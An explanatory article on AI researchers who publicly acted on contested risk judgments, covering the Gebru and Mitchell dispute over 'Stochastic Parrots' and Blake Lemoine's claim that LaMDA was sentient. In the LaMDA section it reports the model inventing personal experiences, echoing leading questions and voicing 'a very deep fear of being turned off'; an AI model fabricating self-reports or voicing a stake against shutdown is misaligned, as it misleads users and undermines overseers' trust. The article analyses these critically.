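# AI researchers who acted publicly on risk judgments their colleagues rejected

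## What it means to act on a risk judgment that colleagues reject

Since 2020, a number of AI researchers and engineers have acted publicly on their conclusion that a system they worked on, or the company they worked for, posed a danger. Their conclusions were minority risk judgments, meaning that most of the relevant colleagues, or those in charge, did not see the danger or weighed it differently. Some resigned, and some published, went to a board of directors or showed documents to outsiders. Several lost their jobs. The best-known cases come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are all frontier companies, meaning companies that build the most capable AI models.

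Most of the disputes concern large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A large language model is a neural network (a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) that has learned to predict text. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence usually means AI far beyond that. Alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, is unfinished. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

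### Four things a dissent can contain

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, claimed that LaMDA, an unreleased language model he had exchanged thousands of messages with, had become sentient. CNN reported that Google reviewed the claim, called it "wholly unfounded" and fired him, and that the wider AI community also held that LaMDA was not close to being conscious. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts Coxon's resignation with Hubinger's decision to stay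 in his job.

Lemoine's colleagues denied the fact he asserted, while Coxon's agreed there was a danger but did not leave with him. Calling both men "rejected" hides this difference, so the parts of a dissent need to be considered separately.

A risk judgment may include a claim about what a particular AI model is or does, such as "LaMDA is sentient." People with access to the model can examine the claim, but they need evidence that would look different if it were false. When Lemoine asked LaMDA what it was afraid of, it replied that it had "a very deep fear of being turned off". A program that predicts likely words based on large amounts of human writing could produce that reply whether or not it felt anything, so the reply is weak evidence of sentience.

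Coxon made claims about the conduct of both his employers. According to Nolan, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had grasped it but were "locked in a race to get there first". He also claimed that executives voice fears in private that they tone down for the press. Insiders can check such claims against their own memory, but outsiders mostly can't unless insiders speak or documents come out.

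A forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement about the future, but it is easy to mistake for a claim about conduct. Coxon, for example, told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to do so later. Readers of his posts might still suppose that he had watched Anthropic cut corners on safety.

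Forecasts also differ in how easily they can be checked. Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported Coxon's warning that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", and a few years of security incidents will count for or against that. Forecasts of extinction are harder to check. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. If the ten years pass without catastrophe, the first researcher had given that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.999, so the result favours the second by a factor of only about 1.11. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", which is nearly true of the overall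 probability. But the developments it depends on (how fast the models improve, whether they break out of test environments, whether anyone finds a working method of alignment) do leave evidence.

Two people can also give different numbers because they disagree about only one factor. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. He objects that "AI" is too vague a name for H. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, doubts that H is high in the near term, but much of his argument is about V. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain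 how they would kill the entire species, and he has never seen that done well. More reports of misbehaving models would raise H but would not answer that objection.

What a dissenter does about a risk judgment can be right or wrong regardless of whether the judgment is correct. Coxon and Hubinger agreed that the danger was real and grave. Both knew the usual argument for carrying on, that if careful developers stop, the least worried will lead the field. Coxon decided that this was not a good enough reason to keep working and Hubinger decided that it was, a disagreement that no measurement of an AI model would settle.

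### Which colleagues

"Colleagues" can mean immediate coworkers, management, or the whole research field. Lemoine's employer and most of the field both rejected his judgment, which makes his case simple. More typically, the groups disagree with each other, as they did in Coxon's case.

Coxon's close peers largely backed him. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. In a post that appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, described his view as common among her peers. Management shared much of his concern but rejected his remedy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS News that the pace of AI was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026), and told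 CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, compares the two men's remedies. Coxon had written that a fix might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing the technology did not mean halting training.

It is harder to tell what the field thinks. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's estimate is also 10 percent, but for a single decade, which is a much stronger claim than one about AI advances in general. Critics like Marcus are also as much a part of the field as the survey's respondents.

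None of these groups' opinions settles whether a risk judgment is right. People inside a frontier company see models that the public has not seen, so Axios' reporters thought it reckless to ignore them. But insiders also joined because they already thought the technology momentous, and many own shares that would gain value if it succeeded. Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Saying that a researcher's colleagues disagreed with him therefore means little without specifying which colleagues disagreed, and about what.

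### The routes open to a dissenter

From the least public to the most, a dissenter can take these routes:

1. An internal memo. It reaches the people who can fix the problem, who are sometimes the people who caused it. It costs the writer least and is the easiest to ignore.
2. An appeal to the board of directors, who can overrule or remove a chief executive. The matter stays inside the company but goes over the managers' heads.
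3. Consulting outsiders, such as academics or specialists at other organisations. This tests the judgment against people with no stake in the company, at the risk of breaching confidentiality.
4. Resignation. The dissenter stops contributing to the work, and gives up access to information and any influence from within.
5. A public statement: a post, an interview, an essay or a paper. Nobody can take it back, and the company can no longer settle the matter quietly.
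6. A complaint to an authority, such as a regulator or a legislature. The filing itself may stay confidential, but it brings in the state, which can compel answers.

Few people take these steps in order. Lemoine began with a document for Google's top executives in April 2022, and by June he was writing on the website Medium that the company had put him on leave. Google said it dismissed him for persistently violating its employment and data security policies. By its account, it judged his claim false and dismissed him for how he raised it, which are separate decisions to assess. Coxon resigned and went public on the same day. He had little to take to a regulator, because a complaint normally has to allege that someone broke a rule, and he reported no such breach at Anthropic.

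Hubinger and Wang spoke publicly and kept their jobs, so speaking out does not require resigning. Researchers can also speak out together. In July 2026, staff at several frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories and Nolan more than 1,300. The letter is an unusual case of dissent because some of the companies' leaders signed it, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

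### Questions and verdicts

Five questions apply to every episode from 2020 onwards:

1. What exactly did the person claim?
2. Who rejected it, and on what grounds?
3. Was the claim reasonable on the evidence then available?
4. What does later evidence show?
5. Did the action fit the judgment?

The wording of a claim matters because people in a dispute often end up arguing about a cruder version of it. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus, in the title of his reply, denied that it is going to, and both claims can be true. Stanciuc also noted that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but never called it fake.

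Some critics answer a claim about risk with evidence, and others by questioning the motive behind it, as when they charge that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations. A motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it does not make the claim false. Coxon replied that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares became his to keep, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Money can also influence people who stay at a company or join one. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave the company and to see its shares fall, and conceded that some risk of distorted incentives remained.

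Whether a claim was reasonable is a separate question from whether it was true. Suppose a tenant smells gas on the stairs of her block of flats and gets her neighbours out into the street. The engineer finds no leak, only that somebody had been stripping paint, but her judgment was still reasonable. Another tenant has been telling people for weeks that the boiler will fail in March, because he dreamt it. It does fail in March, though he had no good reason to believe it would. A landlord who judges the two only by results will trust the wrong tenant next time.

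The same example shows that an action should fit the risk. A tenant who thinks there is a one in twenty chance of a gas leak is right to empty the building and wrong to demolish it. The tenant did not need to be sure, because an explosion would do far more harm than half an hour on the pavement. An AI researcher's choice is harder to weigh, and depends partly on whether a quieter route was open and whether the act could plausibly reduce the danger. Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon's warning did not tell people what to do about it. That is fair as far as the general public goes, but Coxon did urge other researchers to call for different conditions instead of putting their heads down.

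Later evidence counts only if it bears on the claim itself, which popularity does not. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The same caution applies to rejection, since fifty colleagues who dismiss a claim because the first one did count as roughly one opinion. A separate literature addresses how much weight independent expert disagreement deserves.

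Four verdicts describe how a claim stands in December 2026:

- Borne out: later evidence agrees with the claim in substance and, for a dated forecast, at about the stated time.
- Partly borne out: a distinct part of the claim came true, or all of it did, but later or in a weaker form.
- Refuted: later evidence contradicts the claim, or its date passed without the event.
- Untested: the evidence that would decide the claim does not exist yet, or sits inside a company that has not released it.

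Each verdict applies to a single claim, not to the person who made it, so one dissent can receive several verdicts. Coxon's statement that people building AI privately fear it was first confirmed within an hour and a half, when Hubinger replied. His warning about the end of the decade is untested and will remain so for years. A claim that every colleague rejects is still untested, rather than refuted, until somebody produces evidence against it. The four verdicts don't apply to a choice of action, which should be judged only by whether it made sense given what the person had reason to believe.

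## 2020–2021: Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Google's objection to a paper on language models

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen researchers who studied the harm the company's technology could do. In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, so they began a paper together. It eventually had seven authors, five of them at Google.

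Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, ran no new experiments. They collected earlier research to argue that building ever larger language models carried four dangers:

- Training the models uses a great deal of energy and emits carbon.
- The models absorb prejudice from internet text that nobody has examined.
- The training datasets have become too large to document.
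- The output is so fluent that people mistake it for the product of understanding.

### The order to withdraw the paper

Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about the draft, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. Vice reported that she submitted it for internal review on October 7 and received approval a day later. In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, called her to a video meeting at short notice. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove her name and those of her team. The deadline was November 27, the day after Thanksgiving.

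Kacholia sent a list of the paper's supposed flaws to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not give her a copy. By Gebru's account, the list described the paper as handling its topics "casually" and being too bleak about the technology. It also included a claim that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems, but no specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper.

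On December 1 Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise she would leave once her team could manage without her. The second went to an internal list for women in Google's main AI lab. Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. In it, Gebru described the order to retract the paper, accused the company of silencing marginalised people, and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, they made no difference.

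Kacholia answered the next day that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster" than she had proposed, and that parts of the second email were unacceptable from a Google manager. Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that it accepted her resignation. "Dismissal" describes the event better. Gebru had offered to leave, but only on a condition and at a later date, and Google instead ended her employment at once and criticised her conduct in the same message.

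Gebru's offer to Kacholia was proportionate, since it would have given Google most of what it wanted in return for an explanation. Her email to the women's list was less likely to help the paper, because it criticised her managers in front of hundreds of colleagues while she was still negotiating. But she was also protesting about how Google treated women and Black employees, and she believed quieter methods had failed.

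Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would show that Google could police itself. After Gebru's exit, Mitchell wrote a script to search her own corporate email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her account in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google said she had committed several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* adds that investigators and a review committee had recommended discipline.

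Google justified Mitchell's dismissal by citing what she did with company data, and did not mention her views on language models. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported that her union was concerned the company was retaliating for her activism. Without a public account of which files she took, outsiders cannot tell whether the breach deserved dismissal.

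### Dean's objections and the support for Gebru

Dean set out Google's case in a message to staff on December 3. He objected that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He also wrote that it "ignored too much relevant research", saying the authors had disregarded later work showing much greater energy efficiency and left out recent methods for reducing bias.

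The complaint about timing is hard to reconcile with the approval in October. Gebru said she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had warned the public relations and policy staff before she began writing. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

The complaint about missing research had more substance, but the draft had 128 references and mentioned work on smaller, cheaper models, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Gebru and her co-authors argued that such work had not gone far enough. Bender said she was open to adding more references, which is how researchers normally settle such complaints. Reviewers for an academic conference on fairness later accepted the paper, and it appeared in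 March 2021. Mitchell was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and the authors explained in a note that an employer had made some of them remove their names.

Most colleagues who spoke up did not share management's view. By December 4 more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 outside supporters had signed a letter of protest, and the totals eventually reached about 2,700 and 4,300. The signatures are stronger evidence about Google's conduct than about the four dangers, since a person could object to how Google treated Gebru without having an opinion on carbon emissions. But one Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm", and some colleagues thought that both she and the company had acted badly.

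Nobody has established who decided to block the paper, or why. Some employees suspected that Google was protecting a commercially valuable technology. A later complaint, reported by Simonite, makes that suspicion more plausible. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, said company lawyers had changed another paper on language models to play down the problems it reported and remove references to Google's own technology.

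### Energy and carbon

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. The procedure included a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many network designs to find a better one.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) corrected the figure to 3.2 tonnes. Google's engineers had run the search on a small test task and scaled up only the best designs, whereas Strubell's team had assumed that every trial was full-sized. That made the estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, and 88 times too high for Google, which had efficient chips and data centres. Newspapers had also treated the search as part of training every model,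 although developers can reuse its result many times.

Dean co-wrote this correction, which came out in April 2021, a month after *Stochastic Parrots*, so Bender and Gebru could not have cited it. Dean was right to object to the number, but much of the information needed to correct it was inside Google.

The correction also included estimates for newer models:

| Training job | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
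|---|---:|---:|
| Architecture search, as Bender and colleagues cited it | not given | 284 |
| The same search, corrected | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| T5 (Google, 2019) | 86 | 47 |
| Meena (Google, 2019) | 232 | 96 |
| Switch Transformer (Google, 2020) | 179 | 59 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 1,287 | 552 |

Both sides could find support here. Size alone was a poor guide to energy use, as Dean's side maintained. Switch Transformer had more than eight times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as GPT-3, yet training it took about a seventh of the electricity because it used only a small part of the network for each piece of text. But training GPT-3 alone produced nearly twice the emissions given in the discredited estimate, which critics had called exaggerated.

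The larger disagreement was about the trend in energy use and emissions. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues wrote that the feared explosion in data-centre energy use "has not materialized". They cited research showing that consumption had risen only 6 percent since 2010 while computing capacity had grown by 550 percent. In 2022 *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues) predicted that training emissions would fall if the whole field adopted the best methods.

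*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that these impacts were still growing despite efforts to cut carbon. Replacing chips often saves electricity, but making the new ones adds emissions and uses more metal. Patterson's 2021 figures left out manufacturing. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is roughly 375,000 times what GPT-3's training used, although much of it has nothing to do with AI. The International Energy Agency expects the total to reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

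Patterson's team also cited industry estimates that running finished models accounted for 80 to 90 percent of machine learning computation. Bender and Gebru had warned that running models could use far more resources than training them. The 284-tonne figure has been refuted, but the warning that scaling up would do increasing environmental harm has proved correct.

### Bias and undocumented data

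An enormous dataset can still leave most people out. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. Google cleaned one dataset by discarding every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which probably removed many pages that gay and transgender people had written about themselves.

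In 2020, Bender and colleagues already had good evidence that such data affected the models of the time. Researchers had found that BERT, a Google model used in its search engine, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Others had shown that GPT-3 could produce abusive text from harmless prompts.

It is less certain how far the paper's warning about bias applies in 2026. Developers now train models further after the initial text prediction, rewarding them for following instructions and avoiding abuse, so an old test that found slurs in GPT-3 is weak evidence about a current model. This training removes open insults more easily than subtle assumptions, such as that doctors are men. Dean was right that such methods mattered. It remains untested whether they have removed the subtler biases from the newest frontier models, because a fair test would have to compare the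 models' outputs with their training data, which frontier companies do not publish in full.

The authors also warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when a developer collects data without recording what is in it, until there is too much to describe afterwards. They proposed that developers pay for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they could document. The leading companies instead kept collecting. The warning has proved partly right. Outsiders still cannot trace a model's faults to particular data, though often this is because companies keep the data private, not only because there is too much of it. In 2021 the authors had already noted that GPT-3's training data was not openly available.

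### Fluent text and understanding

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a parrot because it stitches together "sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data "without any reference to meaning". The parrot is "stochastic", or governed by chance, because the model combines these forms according to how likely they are to occur together. The paper argues that language pairs form (sounds or letters) with meaning, and that a model trained only on text receives only the form. It concludes that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder", because readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do with any fluent sentence.

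Mathematical results from 2026 refute a strong reading of the claim, which implies that a model can only rearrange what people have already written. In July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was very quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an open problem in the theory of computation since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

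Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. This matters for the argument about the beholder because a fluent but empty proof might charm a human reader, while Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the last.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" states that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". There is also evidence on this from inside the networks. Researchers later trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The network had never been shown a board, but they found a representation of one inside it. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This evidence comes from a board game, which is far simpler than the real world.

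Bender still defends the phrase "stochastic parrots". Her University of Washington page lists a June 2026 interview with *IEEE Spectrum*. According to AInauten's summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she says the phrase refers to language models that produce fluent text without understanding it, and was never an insult or a label for all AI.

A defender can accept the mathematical results and still hold this view. A proof is correct because of its form, which is why a program like Lean can check it, so a machine could excel at proofs without knowing what any word refers to. A proof also doesn't show that the machine intends to communicate anything, and the authors put much weight on such intent. This defence is coherent, but if a system with no understanding can settle problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, we can no longer infer much about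 what it cannot do from its lack of understanding. The authors also doubted that work on ever larger language models was bringing machines closer to understanding language, and feared that it wasted research effort. That doubt has turned out to be the paper's worst guide to what the models would achieve.

The paper's warning about how people read generated text does not depend on what goes on inside a model. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The mistranslation was fluent, so nothing in it suggested an error, and no person was accountable for it. A more capable model makes fewer such mistakes, but readers also have less reason to check its output. Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors also expected people to see a mind behind such text, and Mitchell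 saw the same illusion in Lemoine's claim about LaMDA.

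## 2022: Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient

LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, was a chatbot system that Google announced in 2021 and planned to build into its search engine and voice assistant. Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began chatting with LaMDA in autumn 2021 to check whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory text. By the following spring he had decided that it was sentient, meaning it could feel.

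To be sentient, a system would have to be conscious, or have experiences of some kind. Most people in the dispute used "sentient" and "conscious" interchangeably. Having information about its surroundings does not make a system sentient. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (Shardlow and Przybyła, 2022) gives the example of a thermometer, which registers the temperature without feeling warm.

### How LaMDA came to talk about feelings

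*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers built the system, whose largest version had 137 billion parameters. They first trained it to predict the next piece of text in 1.56 trillion words of web pages and public dialogue, including more than a billion conversations. People chatting online often mention their moods, families and worries, so a program that learns to continue their conversations also learns to produce such remarks.

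Google then adjusted the model using human ratings. Paid workers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and other workers marked whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. From these marks the model learned to estimate how a rater would judge a new reply. In use, LaMDA generated a batch of candidate replies, discarded any that seemed unsafe, and ranked the rest by this score:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

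Each P is the estimated probability that raters would approve. Nothing in the score measures whether a remark about LaMDA itself is true.

The ratings rewarded LaMDA for making things up. If a user said they loved Eurovision, "Me too" scored zero for specificity because it would fit almost any conversation, while adding a remark about Eurovision songs scored one. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, writes that when LaMDA was asked for its favourite island, raters approved of "Hawaii" and marked down "I don't know", although LaMDA had never been to an island. He calls this "bullshitting" and says LaMDA had been trained to do exactly that.

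Google paid workers to check LaMDA's factual statements but told them to skip claims made by an improvised persona, such as having baked three cakes last week. They would presumably also have skipped a claim to feel lonely.

LaMDA could also keep up a role with very little prompting. Thoppilan and colleagues started one conversation with a single line in which LaMDA introduced itself as Mount Everest, and raters found that 91 percent of its later messages suited the role. It sometimes referred to the mountain in the third person. The researchers suspected that it was reverting to its training data, in which the speakers are people. A chatbot given no role would therefore tend to talk like a person, including about having feelings.

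### An interview made from nine conversations

Lemoine's main evidence was *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, a document for Google's executives that reads like one long interview. It combines four conversations that Lemoine held with LaMDA on March 28, 2022, and five that an unnamed colleague held two days later. They cut the material, changed the order of some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions, which they marked as edited. The version Lemoine published later that year under the same title begins with a note that they never edited LaMDA's responses, but according to the internal document, they joined some responses together where they had prompted LaMDA to continue.

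Lemoine was open with his colleagues about merging the conversations, and gave them links to the raw transcripts. But he reported that LaMDA's personality could change from one conversation to the next, so it seems more consistent in the combined interview than it did to him and his colleague.

His questions are a bigger problem. Near the start, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA answered, "Absolutely." He asked what they could discuss to show off its sentience, and later said the conversation was meant "to convince more engineers that you are a person". For a program built to produce plausible replies, claiming to be sentient was the obvious response to these prompts.

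Others showed how easily leading questions produce the desired answer. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), describes a test in which Reed Berkowitz put Lemoine's opening question to OpenAI's GPT-3 but changed "sentient" to "not sentient". GPT-3 replied that it was not sentient. In *Interview with a squirrel*, on AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane used leading questions to get GPT-3 to speak as a squirrel and to say, as the Chicago River, that it enjoyed being dyed green for St Patrick's Day.

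LaMDA also gave the opposite answer when Tiku asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, replying that it thought of itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent" (Tiku, 2022, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*). Lemoine told her that she had never treated LaMDA like a person, so it had assumed she wanted a robot. He was probably right that it was responding to her cues. But if we count LaMDA's claims to be sentient as evidence and dismiss its denials as attempts to please, nothing it says could count against his claim.

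Some of LaMDA's statements were plainly false. It said that it enjoyed time with friends and family, meditated every day, and sometimes went days without talking to anyone. Last Week in AI's *LaMDA’s Sentience is Nonsense* compares the system to a keyboard, which does nothing until somebody presses a key. LaMDA computed only when it had text to respond to, so it could not have been lonely between conversations. When Lemoine asked why it invented experiences, such as being in a classroom, LaMDA replied that it was trying to empathise. If it made up a past to suit the listener, there was little reason to trust its statements about its emotions.

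Lemoine raised the right doubt during the interview when he asked how he could know that LaMDA understood its own words and was not just producing whatever scored well. Story (2022) observed in *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient* that LaMDA's answers assumed the understanding they were supposed to prove.

### His religious and scientific grounds

Lemoine was also an ordained Christian priest. He told Tiku he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. When LaMDA claimed to have a soul and explained what it meant by that, he gave it the benefit of the doubt. "Who am I to tell God where he can and can't put souls?" he wrote on Twitter.

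Lemoine argued in a blog post that everyone in the dispute was relying on personal or religious belief because science had no accepted definition of sentience. He wrote that, as a scientist, he was claiming only that LaMDA was not the same kind of thing as models such as GPT-3. Friendly Letter's *Has an AI program gone sentient and what does that mean* quotes the post at length.

Google's description of LaMDA refutes the narrow claim. LaMDA and GPT-3 both use the Transformer design and learned by predicting text. LaMDA was also trained on human ratings and could consult a search system, a calculator and a translator. Shardlow and Przybyła found no advance in LaMDA over similar models that would make it a better candidate for consciousness.

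Lemoine had a fairer complaint about how Google answered him. He wrote that he had asked the company what scientific definition of sentience it used and what experiments it had run, and had received either silence or corporate language. AI and Faith quotes his account of a manager who did not believe that computer programs could be people and would never change her mind. He called that faith, not science. If he reported her view accurately, he was right, though he had likewise refused to let Tiku's test count against his own view.

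By the end of June, in Magzter's *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend the Machine*, Lemoine dismissed the question of sentience as essentially unknowable and argued that seeming like a person was reason enough to treat LaMDA as one. This was a moral proposal, and a much weaker claim than the one that had made him famous, that LaMDA was sentient.

### From the internal document to dismissal

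Lemoine first took his concerns to the Google staff responsible for such matters, who he said laughed at him. By his account, quoted in BigDATAwire (2022), he then sought outside help, including from Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired the year before. Mitchell had once introduced him to new employees as Google's conscience, but after reading a shortened version of his document, she saw LaMDA as a computer program, not a person.

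Lemoine sent the document to top executives in April. Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, Google's head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claim and rejected it. Agüera y Arcas had much the same evidence as Lemoine but drew a more cautious conclusion. He had argued that the statistics inside a language model amount to understanding, and LaMDA's replies to him had also included claims of consciousness and feelings, but he wrote that the exchange did not prove anything.

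Lemoine then talked to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google, and invited a lawyer to his home to speak with LaMDA. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), he insists that he only made the introduction and that LaMDA "chose to retain his services". He said Google responded with a cease-and-desist letter, a claim Google denied. According to IT World Canada's *Google AI engineer put on leave for violating privacy policy*, he also gave a US senator's office documents that he claimed were evidence of religious discrimination at Google.

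Google put Lemoine on paid leave on June 6, the day after he handed over those documents. Lodewick reports that the suspension followed the publication of the transcripts, but Tiku, writing in the Washington Post on June 11, reports that he went public only after he was suspended. Before he lost access to his account, he emailed an internal mailing list of 200 people with the subject line "LaMDA is sentient" and asked them to take care of LaMDA while he was gone, but nobody replied. Google dismissed him on July 22, and he announced it on a podcast within hours (Kantrowitz, 2022, *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*).

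Google had a strong case for dismissing Lemoine for breaking its confidentiality rules. His document was headed "Privileged & Confidential, Need to Know", and he published the interview from it. Google could enforce those rules without showing that LaMDA lacked feelings. Nor did Google automatically dismiss employees for holding unusual views about machine minds. Two days before the Post's story, The Economist published an article in which Agüera y Arcas argued that neural networks were moving towards consciousness and quoted from his own conversations with LaMDA.

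Google's case against the claim itself was more mixed. The company told Lemoine there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient "and lots of evidence against it". It told Ars Technica that LaMDA tended to follow leading questions and that such systems could just as easily describe being an ice cream dinosaur. That is a good reason to disregard the interview, but it is not evidence that LaMDA felt nothing.

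Google added that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such sweeping claims. Their silence proves little about LaMDA, since they had only the same kind of conversations to go on. But it does count against Lemoine's belief that he knew a person when he talked to one, because if conversation alone could reveal a person, more of them should have noticed one in LaMDA.

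Lemoine responded sensibly to a surprising result by writing the document and asking Mitchell's opinion. His later steps made less sense. Finding LaMDA a lawyer would have been reasonable if it had been a person who feared death, but his evidence barely raised the probability of that. He also combined his case for LaMDA with his own complaint of religious discrimination, so outsiders had to separate the two disputes. In the end, he lost access to the system he wanted somebody to study.

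### Which arguments count against sentience

*A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (Kahn, 2022) reports that almost every prominent researcher who commented thought Lemoine was wrong. The field had been less united four months earlier, when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, tweeted that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". Most of the arguments against Lemoine discredit his interview with LaMDA as evidence but don't settle whether the model was sentient.

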